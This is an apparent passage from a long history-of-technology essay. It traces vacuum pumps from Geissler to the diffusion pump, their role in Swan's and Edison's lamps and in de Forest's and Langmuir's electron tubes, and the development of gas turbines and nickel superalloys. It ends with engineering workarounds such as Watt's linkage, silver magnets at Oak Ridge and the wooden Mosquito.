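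In 1855 the glassblower Heinrich Geissler made a pump that used mercury as its piston for Julius Plücker, a physicist at Bonn who studied electric discharges in thin gases. When the operator raised a reservoir, mercury filled a glass chamber and drove out the air through a valve. Lowering the reservoir drew in more air from the vessel being emptied. Mercury filled every corner of the chamber and sealed itself against the glass, so the pump needed no accurately bored cylinder. Newcomen had used a pool of water on his piston for much the same reason. Geissler's pump reached 0.1 Torr, but working it was slow and tedious.

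In 1865 Hermann Sprengel, a German chemist in London, replaced the single mercury piston with a stream of falling drops. The drops ran past a side tube from the vessel being emptied and down a narrow glass tube, and each carried a little air with it. Chemistry World's *It has long been said that nature abhors a vacuum* reports that an early version could empty a half-litre vessel in 20 minutes. Near the end the drops began to knock, because too little air was left between them to cushion the impact.

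In the 1870s William Crookes and his assistant Charles Gimingham replaced the rubber connections with ground-glass joints and heated the apparatus to drive out gas trapped in its walls. An improved system with seven of Sprengel's tubes reached about 0.00002 Torr. They could measure such pressures because Herbert McLeod had invented a new gauge in 1874. It trapped a volume V of the thin gas and squeezed it into a much smaller volume v, where its pressure p′ was high enough to read. Boyle's law then gave the original pressure:

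p = p′ × v ÷ V.

Compressing gas at 0.001 Torr ten-thousandfold, for example, raises it to 10 Torr, which a mercury column shows as a difference of 10 millimetres.

The McLeod gauge does not measure vapours that condense when compressed, such as water and mercury vapour. Dushman (1922), in *Production and Measurement of High Vacuum*, puts the pressure of mercury vapour in a barometer at two or three millionths of an atmosphere, or roughly 0.002 Torr. A vessel with 0.00002 Torr of air could therefore contain a hundred times as much mercury vapour, unless the experimenter removed the vapour separately.

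Factories needed pumps that a motor could drive. The Geryk pump of the early 1890s had a solid piston sealed with oil. In 1905 the German physicist Wolfgang Gaede built a rotary pump with a drum of curved chambers partly submerged in mercury. As the drum turned, it drew in gas on one side and forced it out on the other.

In his molecular pump of 1913, a cylinder spun at up to 8,000 turns a minute very close to its casing. At low pressure, gas molecules mostly hit the walls rather than each other, and those that hit the cylinder picked up some of its motion, which carried them towards the outlet. Redhead considers the design ahead of its time, because makers could not yet build reliable high-speed machines with such narrow gaps. The design was not widely used until the 1970s.

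Gaede's diffusion pump avoided that difficulty by having no moving parts. It boiled mercury and sent the vapour past an opening to the vessel. Gas molecules drifted into the stream, and the heavy mercury atoms knocked them towards a second pump, which removed them. The mercury condensed on a cold wall and ran back to the boiler. Irving Langmuir, a chemist at General Electric in Schenectady, New York, made a much faster version in 1916. Chemistry World's *A new generation of faster, stronger and more reliable vacuum pumps* says that he directed the vapour at water-cooled walls and that he got the idea from Gaede's paper. Redhead, however, says the two men invented the pump independently.

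The pressures below come from Redhead, and the mean free paths follow from the formula.

| Pump | Date | Lowest pressure (Torr) | Mean free path in air |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boyle's piston pump | 1658–59 | 6 | 0.009 mm |
| Newman's piston pump | 1851 | 0.5 | 0.1 mm |
| Geissler's mercury pump | 1855 | 0.1 | 0.5 mm |
| Edison's Sprengel and Geissler pumps | late 1870s | 0.001 | 5 cm |
| Gimingham's seven-tube Sprengel pump | by 1884 | 0.00002 | 2.6 m |
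| Geryk oil pump | 1892 | 0.0002 | 26 cm |
| Gaede's rotary mercury pump | 1905 | about 0.000001 | about 50 m |
| Gaede's molecular pump | 1913 | 0.0000004 | 130 m |
| Mercury diffusion pump | 1918 | 0.00000002 | 2.6 km |

### Why Swan's early lamps failed

Joseph Swan, a Newcastle chemist, was trying to make electric lamps long before Thomas Edison did. AVS's *Vacuum Science & Technology Timeline* lists a patent for his carbon lamp between 1852 and 1860. He passed current from batteries through strips of carbonised paper in a glass vessel, but the strips soon burned out. Swan and Edison both made successful carbon lamps between 1878 and 1880, using Sprengel pumps. The lack of such a pump may have been what delayed Swan.

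For a rough estimate of what the pump had to do, suppose that a bulb holds 100 cubic centimetres and its carbon filament weighs 5 milligrams. At atmospheric pressure, the bulb contains enough oxygen to turn about 21 milligrams of carbon into carbon monoxide, about four times the weight of the filament. At 1 Torr, there is enough to burn only 0.03 milligrams, or about half of one per cent of the filament.

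Even a small loss of carbon can destroy a filament if the loss is uneven. The same current flows through every part, so in a round filament of radius r the heat produced per unit of surface is proportional to 1/r³. A spot that is 10% thinner than the rest produces 1.37 times as much heat per unit of surface (1/0.9³). It gets hotter, loses carbon faster, thins further and eventually breaks.

Leftover gas also cools the filament. At 1 Torr, the mean free path (the average distance a molecule travels between collisions) is only a twentieth of a millimetre, so molecules still pass heat to one another on the way to the glass. Removing most of the air barely reduces this conduction at first, because each remaining molecule carries heat further. Once the mean free path is much longer than the filament is thick, the heat loss falls roughly in proportion to the pressure. At 0.001 Torr, which Edison's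 pumps could reach, a molecule typically travels about 5 centimetres between collisions, and the gas carries away very little heat. A lamp with a worse vacuum needed more current to give the same light.

These figures make it less likely that the pump alone held Swan back. Geissler's pump existed in 1860, and at 0.1 Torr the oxygen in the bulb could burn less than a thousandth of the filament. But porous carbon and glass hold gas, which escapes when the lamp gets hot. A lamp maker has to heat the parts while the pump is running, or the escaping gas will spoil the vacuum after the bulb is sealed. Redhead traces Edison's vacuum methods to Crookes, who worked them out only in the 1870s. If Swan had received a Sprengel pump in 1860 without knowing how to drive out the trapped gas, his lamps would probably have lasted longer but still failed too soon.

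Sealing metal wires into glass was not the main obstacle. In 1858 Plücker described gases reacting with a platinum electrode inside one of his tubes, so glassblowers could already make seals that let in little air.

Cheap generators were at least as important as pumps to making a lamp that people would buy. Batteries consumed expensive metal, and efficient generators became available only in the 1870s. Even if a lamp had lasted for months in 1860, hardly anyone could have afforded to run it.

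The filament's shape mattered for the same reason. Edison wanted a thin filament with a high resistance so that he could use a higher voltage and less copper. A 100-watt lamp draws 10 amperes at 10 volts but only 1 ampere at 100 volts. The heat wasted in the supply wires grows with the square of the current, so the 10-volt lamp wastes a hundred times as much in the same wires. But a thin filament has less carbon to lose, which made a good vacuum more important.

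Sprengel's pump was available for more than ten years before Swan and Edison succeeded, which is further evidence that a pump alone was not enough. Someone in 1860 who knew all the later methods might have made a long-lasting lamp with Geissler's pump, a lot of patience and a properly heated bulb. They would also have had to build better generators to supply the electricity cheaply.

### The gas in de Forest's Audion

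An electron tube looks much like a light bulb with extra metal parts. A hot filament gives off electrons, and a metal plate with a positive voltage attracts them. The American inventor Lee de Forest placed a wire grid between the filament and the plate in his Audion of about 1907. A weak signal on the grid could control a much stronger current to the plate, so the tube could amplify radio or telephone signals.

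The mean free path shows why a poor vacuum would have stopped electrons from crossing. Electrons are so small and fast that they typically go about 5.7 times as far between collisions as gas molecules do. If an electron's mean free path is L, then

chance of crossing a gap x without a collision = e^(−x/L).

At 1 Torr, an electron travels about 0.3 millimetres on average before hitting a gas molecule, and fewer than one electron in ten million would cross a 5-millimetre gap without a collision. At 0.001 Torr, the average distance is about 29 centimetres, and only 1.7% of electrons hit a molecule while crossing the same gap.

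Even a few collisions matter if they knock electrons out of gas molecules and leave positive *ions*. A nitrogen ion moves about 230 times more slowly than an electron that has crossed the same voltage, so it stays in the gap much longer. If 1.7% of the electrons each made one ion, the ions in the gap would carry roughly four times as much charge as the electrons. At 0.00003 Torr, only about 0.05% of the electrons would collide, and the ions would carry about an eighth as much charge as the electrons. Many collisions create no ion, so both figures are upper limits.

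De Forest's tubes contained enough gas for ions to form at 20 to 30 volts. According to the U.S. Supreme Court's ruling in *De Forest Radio Co. v. General Electric Co.* (1931), the extra current from these ions made the tubes sensitive to weak signals but also erratic. The amount of gas differed from tube to tube and changed as heat released more from the glass and metal. An operator had to keep adjusting the filament current, and if the voltage was too high, the tube glowed blue and stopped working.

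IEEE Cincinnati's *January 2009* (2009) describes how Langmuir found that even traces of gas greatly changed a tube's performance. He claimed to have made a tube without these effects in August 1912. Harold Arnold, a physicist working on telephone amplifiers, first saw an Audion on 14 November 1912 and immediately said that a better vacuum would make it steady and powerful enough for calls across the continent. General Electric applied for a patent on Langmuir's work in October 1913. The company that owned de Forest's rights contested it, and the Supreme Court eventually ruled that Arnold had priority over Langmuir and that neither man's step counted as an invention.

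De Forest had made some progress before either of them. While working for a California telegraph company, he had some tubes pumped out again at high temperature, and by August 1912 the company was running them at 54 volts. General Electric argued that he still wanted some gas in his tubes and did not understand what a very high vacuum could do. The court thought his understanding did not matter, because he had used the method successfully.

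### Whether tubes had to wait for a better pump

Langmuir obtained his vacuum without a diffusion pump. For the experiments he published in 1913 as *The Effect of Space Charge and Residual Gases on Thermionic Currents*, he heated lamps to 360 degrees for an hour while a mercury pump drew out the gas. A trap between the pump and the lamps, cooled with liquid air, froze out water and mercury vapour. He then heated the tungsten filaments to release gas from them, sealed the lamps, and heated the filaments again to remove some of the remaining gas.

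Many physicists had come to doubt that a hot metal would give off electrons in a perfect vacuum. They suspected that chemical reactions with leftover gas produced the current. Their doubts seemed reasonable because well-emptied lamps carried far less current between the ends of their filaments than theory predicted. Langmuir put two filaments in one bulb, heated one and applied a positive voltage to the other. As the hot filament's temperature rose, the current at first increased as theory predicted, but then levelled off. Doubling the voltage raised the maximum current.

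He explained this by *space charge*. Electrons already in the gap repel those leaving the filament, so only a limited number can cross at once. For two large parallel plates x centimetres apart, with a voltage V between them, the greatest current in amperes per square centimetre is

i = 2.33 × 10⁻⁶ × V^(3/2) ÷ x².

For electrodes of any other shape, the current still grows as V^(3/2). When Langmuir raised the average voltage by a factor of 2.07, the law predicted that the current would rise by a factor of 2.98, and he measured 3.05. Clarence Child had derived the same equation in 1911 but applied it only to positive ions.

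The equation contains no term for gas. In a good enough vacuum, the current depends on the voltage and the shape of the tube, so tubes with the same dimensions behave alike. Manufacturers could therefore make tubes that performed consistently, and engineers could put many of them in one circuit without adjusting each by hand.

The pump was probably not the limiting factor between 1907 and 1912. Gaede's motor-driven pump of 1905 could reach pressures well below those Langmuir recommended. The court also listed publications dating back to 1896 on removing trapped gas by heating. In 1910 the physicist Julius Lilienfeld described both the methods and the steady current they produced. John Ambrose Fleming, who had invented a tube without a grid, recommended "a very perfect vacuum" in 1905.

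The judges, however, were deciding whether a skilled person could have worked out the improvement from published work. Working it out is easier than making reliable tubes in quantity, and General Electric claimed that Arnold could not make good tubes until he learned Langmuir's methods. The doubts that Langmuir reported in 1913 also suggest that Lilienfeld's paper had not convinced everyone. But these objections concern knowledge and skill, and do not show that inventors lacked a good enough pump.

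Demand was also low. The court found "little or no practical use" for a high-vacuum tube in 1913, when few people used the Audion. Telephone engineers were an exception because they needed amplifiers for long lines, and Arnold recognized that the tube could meet this need as soon as he saw it.

Someone with Langmuir's knowledge could probably have made a high-vacuum amplifier some years before de Forest's Audion. Gimingham's pump removed enough air by 1884, but mercury vapour would have remained a problem until liquid air became readily available in the 1890s.

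### Putting gas back into the bulb

Langmuir made a better lamp with a much worse vacuum. By 1913 lamp makers were using tungsten filaments, which could run hotter than carbon, but the tungsten slowly evaporated and blackened the glass. Many engineers blamed leftover gas and looked for better pumps. Langmuir found that hot tungsten evaporated even in an excellent vacuum, so better pumps could not solve the problem.

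In a vacuum, an evaporated tungsten atom flies straight to the glass. In nitrogen at atmospheric pressure, it hits a molecule within a thousandth of a millimetre, even in the hot, less dense gas near the filament. It then wanders at random and will probably land back on the filament because it is still so close. Langmuir could therefore run the filament hotter, which produced more light for the same power, without losing tungsten too quickly.

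The gas also carried away heat, which would have offset much of its advantage in a lamp with a thin filament. Langmuir made the filament thicker because its light output grows in proportion to its surface area, while the heat lost to the gas grows much more slowly. His patent, *Incandescent electric lamp*, describes a tungsten wire about 0.25 millimetres thick in an elongated bulb of carefully purified, dry nitrogen. According to a memoir of Langmuir published by National Academies Press, gas-filled lamps soon began to replace arc lamps in street lighting.

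Even with this workaround, the maker still needed a pump to remove the air before adding nitrogen. Langmuir's design required a pure gas instead of a high vacuum, and even a little water vapour was harmful. Hot tungsten splits water, the oxygen carries tungsten to the glass, and the hydrogen then turns the deposit back into metal and forms water again, so the same water can repeat the process many times. The design also depended on tungsten, since a thin carbon filament would have lost too much heat to the gas and could not have run hot enough to make up for it.

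### What lamp and tube makers did for the pump

Lamp makers gave pump builders a market that experimenters had never provided. Redhead describes Edison's hand-operated pumps as too slow and clumsy for industry. Factories replaced such pumps with the Geryk pump and then with Gaede's rotary pump, which manufacturers produced in large numbers. Tube makers used Gaede's molecular pump until diffusion pumps arrived. By about 1920, a diffusion pump with a liquid-air trap could meet the tube industry's needs, according to Lafferty (1981) in *Vacuum*. Engineers later used vacuum equipment for tasks such as melting turbine alloys and making chips.

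Mass production of lamps and tubes relied on *getters* as well as pumps. Getters are chemicals placed inside the bulb to absorb leftover gas, and Lafferty thinks they did more than the pumps to create and preserve the vacuum in early lamps and tubes. A getter keeps absorbing gas after the factory has sealed the bulb, so it can make up for a poor pump and for gas that escapes from the glass later.

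Electron tubes also became instruments for measuring a vacuum. In 1916 Oliver Buckley described a gauge made from a three-electrode tube. Electrons from its filament turned gas molecules into ions, and the current of ions reaching a collector showed how much gas was left. At very low pressures it was much easier to use than McLeod's gauge. Electron tubes, which were made using good pumps, thus helped people test better pumps.

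This gauge could not read below about 0.00000001 Torr. Its electrons produced weak X-rays when they hit the grid, and the X-rays knocked electrons out of the collector. The gauge registered this loss as if ions were arriving, so its reading stopped falling even when the pressure kept falling. From 1920 to 1950 almost every good pump seemed to stop at about this limit, and most people blamed the pumps. Some experimenters had almost certainly reached much lower pressures but could not prove it. Tube engineers understood a similar X-ray effect by the late 1930s, but Redhead found no sign that they discussed it with the people who built vacuum gauges. In 1950 Robert Bayard and Daniel Alpert introduced a gauge with a collector thin enough to catch far fewer X-rays.

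## Heat-resistant alloys and the gas turbine

A lamp filament runs far hotter than any turbine blade, but it carries almost no load. Gas turbine blades bear heavy loads as they spin in burning gas, and in the 1920s most engineers believed that no metal could survive gas hot enough to make the machine worth building. Frank Whittle, the Royal Air Force officer who designed Britain's first jet engine, thought they had overlooked possible gains in efficiency. In *The Whittle Jet Propulsion Gas Turbine* (1945), he recalled a "curious tendency" to assume that compressors and turbines would always be as inefficient as existing ones.

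### Why so little power is left over

In a gas turbine, a compressor draws in air and squeezes it, and fuel burns in the compressed air. The hot gas then expands through a turbine, a wheel with blades around its rim, which drives the compressor through a shaft. Any power left over can turn a generator. In a jet engine, the gas instead leaves as a fast jet that pushes the aircraft forward.

Hot gas does more work as it expands than the same air took to compress when it was cold. But the compressor uses so much of this work that modest losses can leave nothing over. Let r be the pressure ratio, meaning how many times the compressor multiplies the pressure. Let T₁ be the outside temperature and T₃ the temperature of the gas entering the turbine, both in kelvins (degrees Celsius plus 273). If the compressor has efficiency ηc, the turbine has efficiency ηt, and c is the heat needed to warm a kilogram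 of air by one degree, then for each kilogram

compressor work = cT₁(r^0.286 − 1) ÷ ηc

turbine work = ηt × cT₃(1 − 1/r^0.286).

The exponent 0.286 is a property of air. The second bracket equals the first divided by r^0.286, so the turbine does more work than the compressor needs only if

ηc × ηt × T₃/T₁ > r^0.286.

The table applies this to a pressure ratio of 4 and outside air at 288 K (15°C). The last column gives the share of the turbine's power left over when the gas enters at 538°C (1,000°F).

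| Efficiency of compressor and of turbine | Gas temperature needed to break even | Power left over at 538°C |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 1,190 K (about 920°C) | none |
| 70% | 870 K (about 600°C) | none |
| 80% | 670 K (about 400°C) | 18% |
| 85% | 590 K (about 320°C) | 27% |

The calculation ignores smaller effects, such as pressure lost in the combustion chamber, but it agrees with a worked example from the period. Crang, in *A Short History of the Gas Turbine*, describes a machine with a pressure ratio of 4, a 78% efficient turbine and a 68% efficient compressor, and says it would produce no net power at 1,000°F. The formula gives a break-even temperature of 993°F.

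Better airflow can therefore make up for less heat-resistant metal, but using better metal to make up for poor airflow is much harder. A machine with 60% efficiencies would need gas entering at about 1,350°C, roughly the melting point of modern nickel alloys, to have 27% of its turbine's power left over.

### What heat does to a spinning blade

*Creep* is the slow permanent stretching of a metal under load at high temperature. Each blade in Whittle's first engine was 2.4 inches long, with its middle 7 inches from the axis, and he designed the wheel to turn up to 17,750 times a minute. At that speed, every gram of the blade pulls outward as hard as a hanging weight of about 63 kilograms. If a blade has the same cross-section all the way along, the stress at its root is

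stress = ρω²RL,

where ρ is the metal's density, ω the speed of rotation in radians per second, R the distance from the axis to the blade's middle and L its length. For a steel blade this comes to about 290 megapascals, or three tonnes on every square centimetre.

A good steel can carry that load indefinitely when cold. When it is red hot, its atoms move about enough to let parts of the crystal slip past one another, and the blade lengthens until it rubs on the casing or breaks. Over a limited range, engineers can describe the speed of creep by

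creep rate = A × σⁿ × e^(−Q/RT),

where σ is the stress, T is the temperature in kelvins, R is now the gas constant, and A, n and Q depend on the metal. If Q is 300 kilojoules per mole, a plausible figure for steel or nickel, warming the blade from 700 to 750°C makes it creep about six times as fast. A designer can therefore run a blade hotter by accepting a much shorter life.

### The machines before Whittle

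John Barber patented a gas turbine in England in 1791. His design had pistons to pump in air and gas, a combustion chamber, a turbine wheel, and a spray of water to keep the wheel from overheating. Crang is fairly certain that nobody built it.

Franz Stolze patented a more modern design in 1872, with air flowing along the axis through rows of compressor blades, but his machine could barely keep itself running when he tested it in 1900. Crang blames the crude shape of the blades. Early designers treated such a compressor as a turbine in reverse, but air slows down as its pressure rises in a compressor, so it tends to break away from the blades and swirl. The gas in a turbine follows the blades easily because it speeds up as its pressure falls. Charles Parsons, who had made the steam turbine a success, had got his compressors to only 60% efficiency by 1907.

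According to NTNU's *Father of the Gas Turbine*, a machine built by the Norwegian engineer Ægidius Elling produced 8 kilowatts more than it needed to run itself in 1903, with gas entering at only 400°C and a turbine of unalloyed cast steel. He sprayed water between the six stages of his compressor, because cool air takes less work to compress. Without the spray, a machine with a pressure ratio of 2 would have needed efficiencies of about 72% just to run itself at 400°C. *Centenary of the First Gas Turbine to Give Net Power Output* adds that he took the power out as compressed air and had no financial support from industry.

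Elling's machine is strong evidence that a gas turbine could produce some power without special alloys, but its eight kilowatts were far too little to compete commercially with steam. A larger turbine, built in Paris by René Armengaud and Charles Lemale, was meant to give 400 horsepower but could hardly drive its own compressor. They ran water through passages in the blades and also sprayed it into the gas, which cooled the gas to about 850°F (450°C) before it reached the wheel. The blades survived well enough for the trial, so the metal's heat resistance was only part of the problem. At that gas temperature and a pressure ratio of 4, a compressor and turbine that were each 80% efficient would have left about 8% of the turbine's power after driving the compressor.

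From 1905, Hans Holzwarth in Germany tried to reduce the compressor's work by burning the fuel in closed chambers, where the explosion itself raised the pressure. His second turbine was designed for 1,000 horsepower but produced 200. He reached an efficiency of about 13% by the mid-1920s, but his machines needed complicated valves. Crang thinks the effort put into these machines led German engineers to neglect simpler turbines.

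The Swiss firm Brown Boveri, which had built some of Holzwarth's turbines, returned to steady burning in the 1930s. By then, studies of airflow had raised the efficiency of compressors and turbines from about 60% towards 86%. At the firm's Neuchâtel power station, completed in 1939, the turbine produced 15,000 kilowatts and the generator 4,000. The generator's 27% share matches the last row of the table. The station's overall efficiency was 18%, which Turbomachinery Magazine associates with gas at 1,000°F. MIT Gas Turbine Laboratory's *Early Gas Turbine History* records that the machine ran for 63 years.

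Someone who understood airflow that well in 1905 could probably have built a working power-station turbine from ordinary steel. At Elling's 400°C, with a compressor and turbine that were each 85% efficient, it would have turned about 11% of the fuel's heat into power, which might not have been enough to compete with steam. A machine with 1940s alloys but 60% efficiencies would have done worse. Even at a pressure ratio of 2, it would have needed 700°C just to drive its own compressor. Building a turbine that produced useful power was therefore limited by knowledge of airflow more than by materials.

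### Whittle's engine and the nickel alloys

Whittle applied for his jet engine patent in January 1930. He saw that the demands on the turbine would be lower in an aircraft. The cold air at high altitude, at about 217 K, lowers the break-even temperature from about 920°C to 620°C for 60% efficiencies and a pressure ratio of 4. The aircraft's forward speed also provides some of the compression. And the turbine only has to drive the compressor, so the rest of the expansion happens in the jet, without the turbine's losses.

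The Air Ministry rejected the idea because it considered the practical difficulties of a gas turbine too great. Private firms mostly agreed, and the depression made them reluctant to spend. Whittle let the patent lapse. He got started only in 1936, when investors put up £2,000 for a company called Power Jets, so disbelief and lack of money account for most of the six-year delay.

Whittle assumed that his compressor would be 80% efficient, although the general view was that he would be lucky to reach 65%. He also wanted it to multiply the pressure by 4 in one stage, but knew of no such compressor that had exceeded 2.5. He had planned to test each part separately, then decided that this would take too long and cost too much. The engine first ran on 12 April 1937, with steel blades. The compressor performed far worse than he had hoped, but burning the fuel properly was even harder. He spent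 two years on a system that vaporised the fuel before burning it, and eventually abandoned it.

Metal parts also failed in Whittle's tests, but neither Germany's nor Britain's first jet flight had to wait for the British nickel alloys. Hans von Ohain's jet flew in Germany in 1939. According to *A Tribute to a Cambridge Engineering Student* (Cohen and Knell, 1996), a turbine failure ended tests of the second version of Whittle's engine after half an hour at 13,000 rpm, and a broken turbine disc wrecked the third in February 1941. A Whittle engine flew that May, still with steel blades according to *Materials and Structural Problems* (Bose, 2012).

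Whittle had turned to high-nickel blades by September 1942, and Cohen and Knell credit one such alloy, Mond Nickel's Nimonic 80, with overcoming the blade failures. It was based on the familiar mixture of 80% nickel and 20% chromium. Special Metals' *NIMONIC alloy 75* describes an earlier version, with a little titanium and carbon, that manufacturers introduced in the 1940s for Whittle's prototypes.

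Sims (1984), in *A History of Superalloy Metallurgy for Superalloy Metallurgists*, dates the crucial addition to 1929, before Whittle's patent. That year, two groups added small amounts of aluminium and titanium to the 80/20 alloy and found that it crept much less. The additions form tiny particles of a nickel-aluminium compound, whose crystal structure fits closely into the surrounding metal and obstructs slipping. Metallurgists did not work out that these particles existed until about 1940, and could not see them clearly until they had electron microscopes in the 1950s. Before then, they had improved the alloys by trial and error.

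In the United States, good alloys were not enough without a backer and an engine design. American engineers had developed heat-resistant alloys for turbosuperchargers, small turbines that use an aircraft engine's exhaust to compress its air supply. Sims says that they had a clear lead in materials but did not build the first jet engine, and he blames the government and companies for refusing to support one.

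Alloys also mattered more when an engine had to last longer. Germany, short of nickel, put the Jumo 004 jet engine into service with air-cooled blades and accepted a short engine life. ASME's *#100 Belle Isle Gas Turbine* notes that early aircraft engines seldom ran for more than ten hours at a stretch. Engineers adapting one for an Oklahoma power station had to redesign it using creep tests of a cobalt alloy.

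### Gas hotter than the blade can stand

Once compressors and turbines were 85 or 90% efficient, improving the airflow could help only a little more. Hotter gas could help much more, partly because it makes higher pressure ratios worthwhile. In a loss-free machine with pressure ratio r, the efficiency is 1 − 1/r^0.286, which is 33% at a ratio of 4 and 62% at 30. But if the compressor and turbine are each 86% efficient and the gas is at 538°C, the machine produces no net power above a ratio of about 13. From the 1940s on, the heat that blades could withstand therefore limited further progress much more than it had limited the first machines.

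Metallurgists first tried to add more aluminium and titanium, but both react with air when molten. Vacuum melting, which arrived around 1950, solved this problem and removed harmful impurities. Sims calls it the most important process of the first thirty years. Vacuum melting relied on the pumps that lamp and tube makers had helped to pay for. *Creep Resisting Alloys for Aircraft Gas Turbines* (1962) describes two new vacuum-melted Nimonic alloys.

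Stronger alloys are harder to forge, so makers increasingly cast blades. In investment casting, a worker coats a wax model with ceramic, melts out the wax and pours metal into the space. A ceramic core inside the mould leaves passages through the finished blade. Armengaud and Lemale had already cooled blades from within, but casting allowed much finer and more complicated passages.

Air from the compressor flows through these passages. In film cooling, some of it then escapes through small holes and spreads over the blade as a cooler layer. Engineers measure the combined effect by a number φ between 0 and 1:

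blade temperature = gas temperature − φ × (gas temperature − cooling-air temperature).

Bose puts the temperature of the gas entering a modern turbine at about 1,500°C, compared with 718°C in Whittle's engine. If the cooling air is at 600°C and φ is 0.6, the blade stays at 960°C, hundreds of degrees below its melting point, even though the gas is hot enough to melt it. However, the engine uses power to compress the cooling air, which then does less work in the turbine.

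Makers next improved turbine blades by controlling how the metal freezes. An ordinary casting consists of many small crystals, or grains, and creep cracks tend to start at the boundaries between them, especially those that lie across the pull. In the 1960s and 1970s, makers learned to freeze a blade gradually from one end, so that the grains grew as long columns in the direction of the pull. If the grains first have to grow through a narrow, twisting channel, only one gets through, and the whole blade becomes a single crystal. The alloy then no longer needs the carbon, boron and zirconium that metallurgists had added to strengthen the boundaries.

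Some problems appeared only in service. In the 1950s metallurgists added so many strengthening elements that brittle plates formed inside hot blades and cracked them early. They solved this with Phacomp, a computer method that uses the theory of electrons in solids to predict whether a composition will form such plates. Better theory could have prevented those failures. Metallurgists had also reduced the chromium to gain strength, and during the Vietnam War, sea spray sucked into helicopter engines badly corroded the low-chromium blades. Designers could have foreseen this corrosion only if they had thought to test for salt.

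### China and the value of knowing the answer

China's long effort to match foreign jet engines is evidence of how much time people save by knowing that something works. Its engineers could examine Russian engines and read open accounts such as Sims's, which lists the composition of a single-crystal alloy. Western officials and analysts also accuse China of espionage and of illegally copying imported equipment (Wong, 2025, *How Beijing built arms industry to rival the West*).

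In the mid-2000s China still could not make engines equal to the American F110 or the Russian AL-31F, both Cold War designs, according to a Military Watch Magazine assessment relayed in the Bulgarian newspaper Trud's article *Китай направи пробив*. In 2016 the Chinese government combined scientists and resources from dozens of companies and institutes in the Aero Engine Corporation of China and gave it billions of dollars.

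The most advanced result is the WS-15 engine for the J-20 stealth fighter. Observers saw one on a J-20 in January 2022, and the first series-built aircraft with two reportedly flew on 27 December 2025. VietNamNet's *Tiêm kích J-20A lột xác kinh điển thách thức mọi đối thủ* puts the effort at 15 years and the engine's thrust at 180 to 185 kilonewtons, compared with 156 for the F119 in the American F-22. These reports rest largely on footage and outside estimates. They give no figures for how long the blades last, which matters as much as thrust in judging whether China has caught up.

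Older Chinese engines have replaced Russian ones in most of China's new fighters. Carrier aircraft switched later, and they operate in the kind of salt air that ruined engine blades in Vietnam. UA.News' *China reportedly fits J-15T fighters with domestic WS-10 engines* describes photographs of a J-15T arriving for the 2026 Zhuhai air show with two Chinese engines. A year earlier, state television had shown a new J-15T with Russian engines.

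The F110 entered service in the 1980s and the F119 in 2005, so American industry took about twenty years to advance from one to the other, about as long as China took to make the same progress. Knowing what had worked presumably spared Chinese engineers some failed approaches, such as the American attempt to make blades from metals with very high melting points. But the comparison does not show how much that knowledge helped, because China also started with a weaker industry and organised its effort so poorly that it needed the merger of 2016.

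Trud reports that making large numbers of single-crystal blades and turbine discs of consistent quality was a late obstacle. A laboratory can find a blade's composition by analysing one sample, but a factory without the original maker's records has to cast and inspect a great many blades to learn which furnace settings produce few rejects.

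## Ways round a missing tool or material, and what they cost in wartime

An air-cooled turbine blade is a workaround for the lack of a metal that could survive the hot gas without cooling. Engineers can get round a missing tool or material in several ways. They can choose a design in which errors matter less, as Newcomen did when he sealed a rough cylinder with water. They can adjust parts after assembly until the machine runs, which the Scheutzes could do because their difference engine was so small. They can use another material, or protect a weak one by coating or cooling it. They can also get the same result from a different physical principle, as Langmuir did when he slowed the evaporation of a lamp filament with gas instead of seeking a better vacuum.

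### A straight line without a straight guide

Watt's early engines pulled the beam down with a chain. In the 1780s he began admitting steam alternately above and below the piston, which gave nearly twice the power from the same cylinder. The piston now had to push the beam as well as pull it, and a chain cannot push. A stiff rod could push, but the end of the beam moves in an arc and would have dragged the rod sideways, bending it and spoiling the packing.

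In 1784 Watt patented a linkage that guided the top of the piston rod without the need for long, flat guides. Such guides were the obvious remedy, but his workmen would have had to chip and file them by hand, since machines that could plane them cheaply came into use only in the 19th century.

Picture two level arms of equal length, one pivoted at its left end and the other at its right. A short upright link joins their free ends. When both arms swing upwards, the end of one moves slightly to the left and the end of the other slightly to the right. The link tilts, but its midpoint goes almost straight up. If each arm has length L, the link has length ℓ, and the arms swing through an angle θ (in radians), then

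sideways movement of each arm's end = L(1 − cos θ)

sideways movement of the link's midpoint ≈ L²θ⁵ ÷ 4ℓ.

Suppose the arms are 2 metres long, the link between them is 1 metre long, and the arms swing 15 degrees each way. The ends of the arms then move 68 millimetres sideways, but the link's midpoint strays little more than 1 millimetre from a straight line over a stroke of about a metre. In Watt's engine the beam served as one of the arms. He also hung a parallelogram of bars from the beam to reproduce the midpoint's path on a larger scale, so that he could attach the piston rod at the beam's end.

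Watt's linkage replaced long flat surfaces with round pins and holes, which workshops could already make well. He accepted a path that was not quite straight, more ironwork, and joints that needed oiling, and tightening as they wore. He also had to keep the engine's heavy beam. Once planed guides became cheap, builders could leave the beam out. An exact straight-line linkage was invented in 1864, but by then most engine builders had little need for it.

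### Silver for copper at Oak Ridge

War is a hard test of workarounds, because governments spend freely but cannot buy materials that do not exist. The easiest substitutions leave the design unchanged. In 1942 the United States Army needed thousands of tonnes of copper for electromagnets at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, where it planned to separate uranium isotopes for an atomic bomb. The magnets bent the paths of uranium ions, and the lighter ions curved more tightly into their own collector. But munitions makers also needed copper, for brass cartridge and shell cases.

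The Treasury had silver lying in its vaults, and in August 1942 it agreed to lend some to the Army. The loan eventually came to about 13,300 tonnes. A coil's magnetic field depends on the current and the number of turns, whatever the metal, so the engineers could use silver without finding a new way to separate uranium. Silver has about 5% less electrical resistance than copper but is about 17% denser. For a conductor of a given length and resistance,

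weight of silver ÷ weight of copper ≈ 0.95 × 1.17 ≈ 1.11.

The silver therefore replaced about 12,000 tonnes of copper. The first magnets were running by late 1943, little more than a year after the agreement. They soon short-circuited and the Army had to have the coils rebuilt, but the main causes were faulty winding and dirty cooling oil, not the silver.

Using the silver mostly meant extra guards and bookkeeping. Workers collected the dust when they drilled it, and the government returned the last of it to the Treasury in 1970, with losses far below 1%. Silver conducts electricity better than copper, and only its cost had kept engineers from using it in bulk, so the Army's main task was to get permission to use it rather than to invent something new.

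### The wooden Mosquito

Before the war, British planners expected shortages of aluminium and skilled metalworkers, and little work for furniture makers. De Havilland proposed a fast bomber with a wooden airframe. The Air Ministry was sceptical but approved it at the end of 1939, and the first Mosquito flew in November 1940. Factories eventually built nearly 7,800.

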